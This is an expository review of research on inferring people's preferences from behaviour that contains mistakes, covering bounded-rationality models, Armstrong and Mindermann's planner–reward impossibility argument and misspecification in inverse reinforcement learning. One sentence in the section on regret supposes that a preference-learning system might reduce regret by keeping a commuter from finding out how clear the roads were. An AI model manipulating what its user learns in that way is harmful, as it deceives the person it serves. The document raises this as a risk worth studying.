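People also seem to distinguish between kinds of mistake. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed participants a character who uses up a key on the way to a red gem and then can't open the last door. Participants recognised that the character wanted the red gem, but a softmax model's inference shifted towards a yellow gem because it was the only one still within reach. A model with separate mistakes in goals, plans and actions matched participants' judgements closely, with correlations of 0.87 in this task and 0.86 in one where a character spelled words with blocks. In the block task, softmax also did well on planning mistakes, probably because the character could undo them in one or two moves. Planning errors can therefore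 look like random slips when they are short-lived, but not when they are irreversible.

Both studies tested how people interpret behaviour that researchers designed. They show that observers find these explanations natural, but they don't show that the explanations are correct for real behaviour.

### Wrong beliefs about how the controls work

People can know exactly where they are and still be wrong about what their actions do. For example, a driver who skids on ice may be steering almost perfectly for a dry road. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models this kind of error by replacing the true transition probabilities in the soft Bellman equations with those the person believes to be true.

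To learn these beliefs, Reddy and colleagues first observe people doing tasks with known rewards. One task isn't enough, because any action makes sense if the person believes it leads straight to the goal. With several goals, the same beliefs have to explain movements towards all of them. An observer who knows the beliefs can then infer the rewards in a new task. In simulations, this two-step method recovered the rewards of agents with false beliefs, while standard maximum causal entropy IRL failed to. Inferring rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method.

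Reddy and colleagues then tested the method on twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as though they underestimated gravity. The beliefs that best explained their play matched a slower version of the game. A computer assistant worked out where each player expected an action to take the craft, and chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

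This is good evidence that the fitted beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Someone who understood the game but reacted slowly might play much the same way. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the true rules and plan with simpler ones to save effort. In that case, the problem is limited planning rather than a false belief, and explaining the rules wouldn't help.

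### Limited planning instead of random error

Softmax makes an action's probability depend on its true value, however hard that value is to work out. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. They go to the orange star when the route to it is easy to find, but choose the blue one when the route to the orange star is just as long but harder to find. Softmax predicts the same choice both times, because the values haven't changed.

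Jacob and colleagues replace the noise level with a budget for how much computation the person does before acting, such as the number of steps they look ahead. The observer doesn't see the budget and infers it along with the person's goals, by averaging over all possible budgets. This is practical for methods that improve an answer step by step, because one long run also produces the answers that shorter runs would give.

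They tested the approach in three settings. In mazes, simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The budget model predicted 44% of their next moves, against 20% for softmax, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The β values inferred by softmax hardly differed between agents. But the agents were built to follow the budget model, so the test shows only that softmax is a poor substitute when planning really is limited.

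The second setting used nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour and another picks it out from three. Here the budget is how many times players reason about what the other will understand. When Jacob and colleagues let the budget or β vary with players' skill, the budget model identified 84.0% of the colours and softmax 83.9%. When they let it vary with difficulty, softmax was slightly ahead, by 83.5% to 82.7%. A model in which players don't reason about each other reached 83.3%, so there was little room for improvement.

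In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2% of human moves. The comparison model, which varies how much players rely on calculation rather than first instinct, predicted 43.8%; the budget model was not compared with softmax. Inferred budgets grew with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. These patterns make sense, and they support the budget model better than its small lead in accuracy does. So far, though, models of limited planning have predicted people's next move or word little better than simpler models.

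Limited planning can also resemble temptation. Skalse and Abate treat both as forms of discounting. A planner with a limited horizon counts rewards in full up to some number of steps and ignores everything later. In one of their examples, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16 and the benefits afterwards have a reward of 30. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person buys a membership. Once they have it, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

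Someone who looks only one step beyond the current action does the opposite. They don't buy the membership, because they foresee the effort of exercising but not the benefit. If a friend gives them one, the benefit is only one step away, so they exercise. An observer who knows only that neither person exercises can't tell them apart, but could do so by giving each a free membership and seeing who uses it.

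### Changing one thing at a time

The same approach works for the café. The table shows what should happen to someone who usually goes to the near café, under each of four explanations.

| Reason for choosing the near café | They learn that the far café is open | They commit to a café the day before | The far café becomes easier to find, but no closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy preference for it | No change | No change | No change |
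| Ignorance of the opening hours | Switch to the far café | No change | No change |
| Temptation on the day | No change | Switch to the far café | No change |
| Limited planning | No change | No change | Switch to the far café |

Real changes rarely affect only one of these causes. Committing a day early also gives people more time to think, which could help someone whose planning is limited. It might also reduce noise, but then a person who really prefers the near café would go there more often.

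Observers who can't change the situation can look for natural variation, such as a day when the far café puts up a sign. They also need to watch for long enough. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a small error elsewhere could easily score lower, so choosing the model that predicts best may mean inferring the wrong preference. Records that cover many people for a few days each make this worse, because they seldom show how a plan ends.

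### Comparing unfinished journeys

Observers can also ask questions that don't depend on what the person believes. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, study people who compare short clips of behaviour. They assume that people score a clip by

the total reward in the clip + the reward they expect after it ends

The second part depends on the person's beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose a coffee is worth 2 at the far café and 1 at the near one, but the person thinks the far café has only a 20% chance of being open. One clip ends at the far café's door, which they value at 0.4, and another ends at the near café's door, which they value at 1. Leaving the walks aside, at β = 1 they prefer the near café's clip 65% of the time. If both clips instead show someone drinking the coffee and returning to the same desk, the person expects the same thing to follow each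 clip, so their expectations cancel out and they prefer the far café's clip 73% of the time.

Clips with different endings can also work if the observer estimates rewards and expectations separately. The regret model of Knox and colleagues can't do this when people have false beliefs, because it assumes that they know the true value of each action. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and reappear at the opposite one, so the two preferred different clips. The method still recovered the same reward function from both. Even on this grid of only 25 squares, it needed about 15,000 comparisons for an average error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clips that ended in the same place required fewer.

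The method depends on people scoring clips in the assumed way, and Marklund and Van Roy didn't test it on real people. It also deals only with beliefs, so if temptation affected how someone judged a clip, it would also affect the inferred rewards.

### Interventions that reveal a bias

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines biases in how people learn from experience. A simulated person chooses repeatedly between options that succeed or fail at unknown rates. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes.

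Biechy and colleagues first consider a fixed bias, which makes a person misread outcomes at a constant rate. Suppose a café serves good coffee on 40% of visits, and a customer mistakes half of the bad cups for good ones. The customer judges 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of cups to be good, and so learns and chooses exactly like an unbiased customer of a café where 70% of cups are good. Biechy and colleagues prove that no record of choices, however long, can distinguish the two customers, though an observer who could also taste the coffee could tell them apart.

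Confirmation bias, by contrast, depends on what the person already believes. The more certain a customer is that a café is good, the more bad cups they excuse. In the simulations, people with this bias often got stuck with a worse option, and after 1,000 rounds they had lost 17 times as much as unbiased people. The impossibility proof covers only fixed biases, and nobody has yet shown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from choices alone.

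An observer can reveal confirmation bias by making a person's favourite option fail every time. An unbiased person soon gives up on the option, while a person with strong confirmation bias keeps coming back. In simulations, the two groups became easy to tell apart after 16 rounds when the observer also forced people to keep choosing the option, and after 27 when they could choose freely. The same intervention can miss a fixed bias. For example, a café customer who overlooks some good cups of coffee but recognises every bad one will react to a run of bad cups just like an unbiased customer of a worse café.

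These results apply to simulated learners with a known form of bias. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that real users would not put up with 16 failures in a row, and argue that researchers should never fabricate outcomes. Telling someone truthfully that a café is open is much easier to justify, but the observer must first suspect that the person doesn't know it.

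## Can more observation settle what was preference and what was error?

Someone who switches to the far café after hearing that it is open seems to have preferred it all along, but an observer could also claim that this person prefers the near café and enjoys acting on announcements. Both accounts fit everything the person does, with or without the announcement. The second sounds silly because we assume that people choose better when they know more, but no record of café visits can prove that assumption.

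In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation still couldn't work out what the person wants. The observer would also need an assumption that doesn't come from the person's behaviour. Watching people in new environments can reveal their rewards, but not if the observer doesn't know how they plan.

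### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is the planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The person's policy π is then

π = p(R)

The observer knows the policy π and wants to split it into a planner p and a reward function R. But any reward function fits any policy under some planner. To prove this, take any R and any π, and let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is, so that p(R) = π.

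The proof doesn't depend on using a planner that ignores the reward, which may seem like cheating. The planner only has to produce π for the one reward function in question, and could plan perfectly for all others.

Suppose a commuter drives on dry mornings and takes the train on wet ones. The table shows four pairs of planner and reward function that produce this behaviour. A greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and an anti-greedy planner picks the one with the lowest. The last column shows what a travel assistant would book if it trusted the reward function in that row.

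| Planner | Rewards when dry (car, train) | Rewards when wet (car, train) | The assistant books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Car when dry, train when wet |
| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Train when dry, car when wet |
| Greedy, but wrongly thinks that rain makes driving 2 points worse | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | Car every morning |

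Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three pairs degenerate. An observer can build them for any behaviour, by assigning no reward to anything, a reward to whatever the person does, or a penalty to whatever the person does. The fourth, a stable preference with a specific mistake, is the kind of explanation people give of one another. Watching more mornings can't help the observer choose among the four, because they all predict the same choices.

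### How much could a helper lose?

Suppose the assistant knows only that each reward lies between −1 and 1. If it always books the car, it could lose 2 points a day, because the car might be worth −1 and the train 1. If it tosses a coin to choose between them, it loses at most 1 point a day on average.

No policy can improve on that guarantee. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and co-authors to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. For the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, the assistant's loss under that function and its loss under the reversed function always add up to the gap, so one of the two must be at least half of it.

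The bound describes the worst case. An assistant that considers some reward functions more likely than others can expect to do better, but the commuter's policy doesn't show which ones are more likely.

### Why simplicity does not help

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Perhaps by that standard a simple preference combined with a few simple biases would rank above the degenerate pairs.

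Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. For any pair that fits the person's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. That takes very little extra code, so the policy can't be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Adding a little more code to a program for the policy produces any of the three degenerate pairs, so they are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

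Simplicity also fails to separate a person's true reward function from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

The two reversals cancel, and they lengthen the model's description by only about two minus signs. For example, someone who loves their family and treats them well can be redescribed as someone who hates their family and is very bad at harming them.

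Small differences in length can matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But the programming language largely determines which of two reversed explanations is shorter. For example, a language with a built-in command for finding the largest number in a list makes maximisers simpler to describe than minimisers.

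Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy. The greedy pair is slower because it has to check every action against the policy, but a planner with access to the reward function's code can avoid the repeated work. Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still mix them, for instance by using the indifferent planner on dry mornings and the greedy one on wet mornings.

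### Where the argument is informal

All of this depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the program for the true pair takes one character and the program for every degenerate pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the conversions between pairs add at most c bits. They leave the acceptable size of c to intuition and note that "reasonable" has no settled definition.

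A bigger gap is that Armstrong and Mindermann show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but only conjecture that the pair people would recognise as correct is not. They support the conjecture with qualitative arguments. The correct pair has to specify how large each mistake is in each situation, while a degenerate pair needs no such details. In one well-known experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, between cultures and even with their own earlier answers, so choosing one person's verdict adds information that isn't in the policy. Centuries of work on rationality have also produced no simple method for separating preferences from errors.

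These arguments show that the correct pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. If brains produce behaviour by applying something like a planner to something like a reward function, the shortest program for the policy might work the same way, and nobody has ruled this out. In that case, the degenerate pairs would contain the correct pair plus a little extra code, so a preference for simplicity would slightly favour the correct pair.

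The argument also seems to be a problem for physics. A physicist could do without laws by putting everything that ever happens into the initial conditions, and the resulting theory might be only slightly less simple. But a physicist who knew the result of every possible experiment would have little left to discover, whereas an observer who knew a person's whole policy would still have to decide which actions to support and which to correct. The conjecture is the weakest part of the case, but the problem of the reversed pair remains even if the conjecture is false.

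### Softmax as a choice of planner

To infer a reward function by Bayes' rule, an observer needs to know how probable the behaviour is under each candidate. That probability is an average over planners:

P(π given R) = the sum, over planners p, of P(π given R and p) × P(p)

The observer can't calculate how likely each set of preferences is without first deciding how likely each planner is. Assuming softmax with a known β gives one planner a probability of 1.

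The commuter in the earlier example either cares only about time (values of 2 for driving and 1 for the train) or finds driving stressful (0 and 1). With β = 1, two train journeys raised the observer's belief in the stress hypothesis from 50% to 88%. If the observer considers β = −1 equally likely, so that the commuter may tend to choose the worse option, a train journey has a probability of 27% or 73% under either hypothesis, depending on the sign of β. After a hundred train journeys, the observer is almost certain that the commuter either finds driving stressful and tends to choose the better option, or cares only about time and tends to choose the worse one, but the probability of the stress hypothesis is still 50%.

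We reject β = −1 as a model of commuters because of a prior belief about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs about the reward function or the planner "normative assumptions" when observation alone can't establish them. They compare the problem to the philosopher David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

Tests like Rust's can show that softmax predicts choices badly. But even if softmax predicted all choice probabilities perfectly, a different planner paired with a different reward function would predict them equally well.

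### Learning the planner from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward*, tried to learn how people plan instead of assuming it. They trained a neural network to take a map and a reward function and return a policy. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, but this isn't enough, because the reversed pair also satisfies this assumption. So they added one of two other assumptions. In one method, the observer knows the reward function for some tasks, learns the planner from those, and then infers the rewards in the others. In the other, the observer assumes the person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate simulated optimal agents, and training then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

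They tested both methods on twelve kinds of simulated agent in small mazes. Six had no added noise: an optimal agent, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one and two types of hyperbolic discounter. The other six were noisy versions of these. The score is the reward that an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

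| What the observer assumes | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 67.0% |
| The agent uses softmax | 79.7% |
| The rewards in some tasks are known | 89.5% |
| The agent is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Neither known rewards nor near-optimality | 2.6% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without a starting point, training found planners and rewards that reproduced the behaviour, but the rewards had almost nothing to do with what the agents wanted. Yet when Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, the version with no starting point predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 64% for the version that began near optimality, so choosing the better predictor would have meant choosing the model with useless rewards.

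Learning the planner lowered performance in one respect, because the neural network planned only approximately. For the optimal agent, an exact planner scored 98%, compared with 87% for the method with known rewards and 86% to 89% for two versions of the near-optimal method. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approximation reduced performance by more than learning the planner improved it. This is true of the agents without added noise, but learning compares better in their full results, where the exact planner did very badly with several noisy agents and averaged only 72% over all twelve agents.

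The simulated agents also made the problem easier, because most were close to optimal and each had the same bias in every maze. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, so a planner learned from one kind of task may not apply to another.

### Where known rewards come from

Someone has to decide what a person wanted in the tasks with known rewards, though in some settings this is hardly controversial. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and co-authors, who assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, the analyst can infer the players' beliefs about their chances from where they serve, provided that those beliefs follow a fairly simple formula. If a player serves to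 the wrong side too often, the analyst can attribute this to a false belief, because it is implausible that professionals prefer serving to one side for its own sake.

Daily life offers fewer cases in which the reward is known. No rules specify a commuter's reward for arriving on time, and an analyst who guesses it wrongly will learn the wrong planner and then apply it to everything else.

### Limits on how much people lose

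A much weaker assumption about the planner may be enough. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only an upper limit on how much each person loses through their mistakes, measured by the person's own reward function, and let the mistakes follow any pattern. They then keep every reward function that respects all the limits.

For example, suppose the rewards for the car and the train are both at least 0 and add up to 1, and a commuter drives on 70% of mornings. If the car is better, the commuter loses 30% of the gap between the rewards on average, and if the train is better, 70% of it. If the average loss is at most 0.1, the car can be at most 0.33 points better and the train at most 0.14 points better. If a second commuter with the same preferences always drives and loses at most 0.05 on average, the train can be at most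 0.05 points better.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding people never widens the range of possible reward functions. With enough variety in behaviour and tight enough limits, the range can shrink to reward functions under which the truly optimal policy is optimal, even if nobody in the data comes close to following it. Even loose limits can narrow the range. Knowing only that the second commuter loses less than half a point would exclude the reversed reward function, in which the train is worth 1 and the car 0.

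The method works only if the limits are correct, and the observer has to learn them from something other than the behaviour. It also can't exclude the indifferent pair's reward function, which values everything equally, so Kim and colleagues need other criteria to rule it out.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a different assumption, that a person's policy stays the same over time. It infers rewards from someone who is still learning, and assumes less about them than noisy optimality does. But by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, any such method still needs some assumptions about the learner.

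### Asking people

People can also say what they want. If the commuter takes the train and later says "I wish I had driven", most listeners would conclude that the train was a mistake. But speech is also behaviour, and a planner could produce the same remark for many reasons. The commuter may be making conversation, or hoping for a lift tomorrow. A listener has to assume that the remark is sincere to learn anything about preferences from it.

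*Normative assumptions: regret* examines the assumption that people's expressions of regret are usually accurate. This assumption, combined with a preference for simple explanations, rules out some false accounts of what people want. However, regret is sincere only in some situations, and specifying them brings back much of the complexity that the assumption was meant to remove. One remedy is to ask people when regret is likely to be genuine and to trust their answers. A system that relied on regret alone might also try to minimise regret itself, perhaps by preventing the commuter from finding out how clear the roads were.

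*Normative assumptions*, a companion piece, extends the idea to emotions and the stories people tell about themselves. It concedes that these sources conflict, and that different people and cultures would resolve the conflicts very differently.

### Looking inside the mind

Two people who act identically may differ in how they reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and the two compare hands. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his manner that he holds the unlikely pair. Both explanations fit the call, even though their reward functions are exact opposites.

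If Alice were a computer program, one could read her code. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. The code seems to settle the question, but only if the variable named "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Brains don't have labelled variables, so a neuroscientist would have to decide what each pattern of activity represents before inferring a preference.

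In practice, an observer could watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. If she then bets to win, most people would say she wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would convince people, but argue that it would do so because people already share many normative assumptions.

### Shared judgements

People constantly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement to show that people share assumptions which go beyond simplicity and which they didn't learn from observation.

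In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) responds to a forum user called Veedrac, who objected to the reversal argument. Veedrac argued that simplicity may not distinguish two pairs of mathematical functions, but could still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong replies that a preference is an interpretation of a person, not a physical fact about them. People find this interpretation easy because they evolved to understand others by analogy with themselves. A machine without this ability could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational.

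This reply is convincing if nothing in the brain corresponds to a preference. Veedrac has a point if something does, such as a mechanism that assigns values to options and passes them to a separate mechanism for choosing. The more natural description of the brain would then be the more accurate one. Someone would still have to argue that a helper ought to promote those values.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) wrote that the theorem is no reason for radical scepticism, and that its practical importance depends on how many normative assumptions a learner needs. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases give the learner a rough idea of what a preference is, and it can learn the rest from psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for this to work. For instance, paying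 more for wine after seeing a high number is a bias, while paying more after hearing pleasant music might be a taste, and the two look much alike to an observer. A learner would then need new labels for every unfamiliar case, and would make its worst mistakes in cases nobody had labelled.

In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If a commuter keeps driving but approves when an assistant books the train, at least one response must be biased, and Martin thinks approval is usually less biased. This assumption is also normative, though modest. Martin expects a learner would still need some labelled examples of bias, but perhaps far fewer, and considers the number an empirical question.

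## How wrong are the inferred preferences when errors do not follow the assumed form?

An observer's assumption about how people choose is never exactly right. Suppose a commuter takes the better of car and train on nine mornings out of ten, and on the tenth is half asleep and picks one at random. If the car is better, they drive on 95% of mornings. An observer who assumes softmax with β = 1 concludes that driving is 2.94 points better, whatever the real difference is.

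The observer knows which option is better but may be badly wrong about how much better. If the real gap is 10 points and the city introduces a toll worth 5, the observer predicts that the commuter will drive on 11% of mornings, but the commuter will still drive on 95%. How much a wrong noise model matters therefore depends partly on whether the observer needs to know only which option is better or also by how much.

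### Getting the best policy right

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines a model as robust to some other kind of behaviour if an observer who applies the model to unlimited data of that kind always infers a reward function equivalent to the true one. The observer must also infer an equivalent reward function when the model is correct, and the model must be able to produce any policy the observer might see. "Equivalent" can mean that the two reward functions have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

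By the more lenient standard, softmax over optimal values is very robust. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer infers the right optimal policies if, in every state, the person takes every action with positive probability and the truly best actions are the most likely. The errors can otherwise follow any pattern. This works because the observer calculates action values from the logarithms of the action probabilities, so the most likely action is always inferred to be the best. The half-asleep commuter meets the condition. If a person's behaviour does not meet it, the observer will get the optimal policy wrong for at least one reward function.

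By the stricter standard, softmax tolerates only a wrong β. Suppose driving is worth 2, the train 1 and cycling 0 to a commuter who keeps underestimating how long cycling takes. They drive on 60% of mornings, cycle on 25% and take the train on 15%. The observer correctly infers that driving is best but ranks cycling above the train, and so would recommend cycling when the car is unavailable.

Perfectly optimal behaviour falls outside the condition because it gives worse actions a probability of exactly zero, which softmax never does. This hardly matters in practice, since most sensible algorithms would treat those actions as very unlikely. The reverse mistake, assuming perfect optimality when the person makes errors, is more serious. The observer must then treat every action the person takes as optimal, including slips, so the model is not robust to any error.

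Maximum causal entropy behaviour falls outside because it can favour a worse action that leads to more options. In the earlier example with β = 1, L gives 1 point and R leads to four options worth 0.8 points each, yet the person picks R 77% of the time. An observer who assumes softmax over optimal values concludes that R is 1.19 points better than L, when it is 0.2 points worse.

The opposite mix-up can be just as misleading. If L is worth 0.8 and each of the four options after R is worth 1, somebody who uses softmax over optimal values picks R 55% of the time. An observer who assumes the maximum causal entropy model would expect them to pick R more often, because it leads to four good options. If the observer knows that L is worth 0.8, they conclude that each option after R is worth only −0.39, and so that L is better.

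### When the best action is not the most common one

Combining data from several people can break the condition even if each person is competent at something. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 demonstrators on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that move a traveller elsewhere on the grid. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and ignored the rest, so at most one of the 20 used any given portal, even where it was worth using.

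Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly optimal behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour under the inferred reward, so a score of 0 is ideal. Maximum entropy IRL scored 0.564 with one demonstrator and 0.550 with all twenty. It improved so little because it treats frequent behaviour as a sign of high reward, and the demonstrators made similar mistakes, which did not average out. Their own method, which assumes only a limit on each demonstrator's loss, improved from 0.389 to 0.043 over the same increase in demonstrators.

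Maximum entropy IRL improved from 0.594 to 0.330 when each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. But the last of these demonstrators was optimal, and the rival method reached 0.002. The pattern was similar when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The model trained with maximum entropy IRL preferred a correct answer to a slightly wrong one only 32% of the time, which is below chance, compared with 70% for their method.

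A single short-sighted person can also break the condition. Suppose someone looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward of 1, ignoring a more distant reward that is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. The person would take the same walk in both cases, so it contains no information about the distant reward. An observer who assumes softmax with β = 10 nevertheless becomes almost certain that the distant reward is worth 1, and gives 4 a probability of about one in five trillion even when 4 is the true value.

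In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated several biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and false beliefs about how much control people have. They found that observers who assumed softmax with β = 10 could infer preferences less accurately than observers who ignored the behaviour and kept their initial beliefs. Observers who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than those who assumed softmax. Modelling short-sightedness helped even when observers confused two kinds of it, a limited planning horizon and a low discount factor.

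If the observer knows the bias exactly, biased behaviour can reveal more about preferences than optimal behaviour. In one of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a driver merges between two other cars, and the observer must infer which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed. The table gives the average probability the observer assigned to the true weight, converted from the paper's average log loss.

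| How far ahead the driver plans | Probability of the true weight |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% |
| 5 steps | 44% |
| 7 steps | 25% |

The observer started by giving each of the four weights a probability of 25%. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their weight, so the observer learned almost nothing from them. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise.

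Chan and colleagues tested several biases in 20 small random MDPs. At some strength, every bias except one based on prospect theory made behaviour more informative about reward than optimal behaviour. Softmax noise did too, because an observer can tell from error rates how much options differ in reward. All the people were simulated, and an observer of real people would need some way to learn their bias.

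### Options the person did not have

Sometimes a person chooses well, but the observer is wrong about which options they had in mind. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A cheaper, larger pack is on the same shelf. An observer who assumes that the shopper compared the two concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

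Freedman and colleagues simulated people who chose the best path available to them across a grid with patches of lava. The observer assumed softmax choice and had a different list of possible paths from the person's. The loss is the reward that a robot gives up by relying on the observer's list instead of the person's. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake in the observer's list, because the robot usually ended up with an equally good route. The mean loss varied much more across types.

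| Who has the best path on their list | How the lists differ | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Each has paths the other lacks | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| Only the observer | The observer's list includes all of the person's paths | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Only the observer | Each has paths the other lacks | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The largest losses occur when the person's choice is the worst one on the observer's list of options. Suppose a commuter's car is being repaired on the day of a rail strike, so they can only take the bus or walk for two hours, and they take the bus. An observer who doesn't know about the repair or the strike, and hasn't thought of walking, thinks the commuter turned down the car and the train for the slowest option. The observer concludes that the commuter enjoys slow journeys, when in fact they prefer fast ones.

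In other cases the mistakes cancel out. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either list and the two lists are equally likely to be swapped. When both lists contained the best path and one list included everything in the other, the average loss was 0.04 if the observer's list was too short and −0.04 if it was too long. They therefore suggest that observers err towards long lists.

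That advice reduces the risk of the worst mistakes, but a long list can still mislead the observer. In another of their simulations, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so took a long route through lava. The observer's list also included a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The observer assumed the person had rejected this path, and the loss was 0.67. The list is also too long in the peanut example.

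### Mistakes that cluster in certain comparisons

When people compare two clips or two answers, the pattern of their errors can matter more than how many they make. Suppose an annotator always prefers the better clip but picks the worse one 40% of the time, at random. The annotator will still pick the better clip in 60% of repeated comparisons. If the annotator instead always gets the same 40% of pairs wrong, repeating the comparisons doesn't correct the errors.

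In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) call errors feature-dependent when they depend on what is in the clips being compared. They trained three simulated robots, a walker, a cheetah and a quadruped, on comparisons from a scripted annotator whose errors followed various patterns. The training method tries to detect wrong answers by looking for answers that strongly contradict the current reward model.

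With 10% of answers wrong, eight kinds of clustered error led to worse performance than random errors in 20 of 24 cases. Each result is an average of only five widely varying runs, so many of the individual differences are uncertain. Some were large, however. With 30% of answers wrong, the cheetah scored 473 when the errors were random and 182 when they fell on the pairs that the reward model found hardest to rank. A wrong answer about such a pair barely contradicts the model, so the method doesn't detect it. Three simpler methods without error detection often did as well or better.

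Clustered errors can also be less harmful than random ones. With 40% of answers wrong, the walker scored 360 when the errors fell on clips with similar movements and 120 when they were random. Similar clips usually have similar rewards, so confusing them makes little difference.

Li and colleagues also used AI models as annotators to compare images. In a task where the robot balances a pole, the smallest model answered wrongly 46% of the time, yet the robot trained on its answers scored −201, much better than the −2,237 it scored with random errors at the same rate. Most of the model's wrong answers concerned nearly identical images. In a football task, the goal sometimes almost hid the ball, so an annotator could overlook a difference that mattered. The robot could not learn that task from any of the AI annotators' answers.

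### A slightly wrong discount factor or timetable

The observer also has to assume a discount factor and the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved in a 2023 paper that if either is wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies. They supposed then that a small mistake would still give roughly the right policies, but their longer 2024 paper proved that even this is not guaranteed.

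The reason is potential shaping, which adds penalties and bonuses to a reward function without changing behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 950 points for arriving at the station cancels a bonus of 1,000 points one step later, so an observer who assumes 0.95 can't rule out a reward function that contains both. If the commuter's discount factor is really 0.96, the bonus is worth 960 points on arrival. Under that reward function, going to the station gains the commuter 10 points, which outweighs all the other rewards in their morning.

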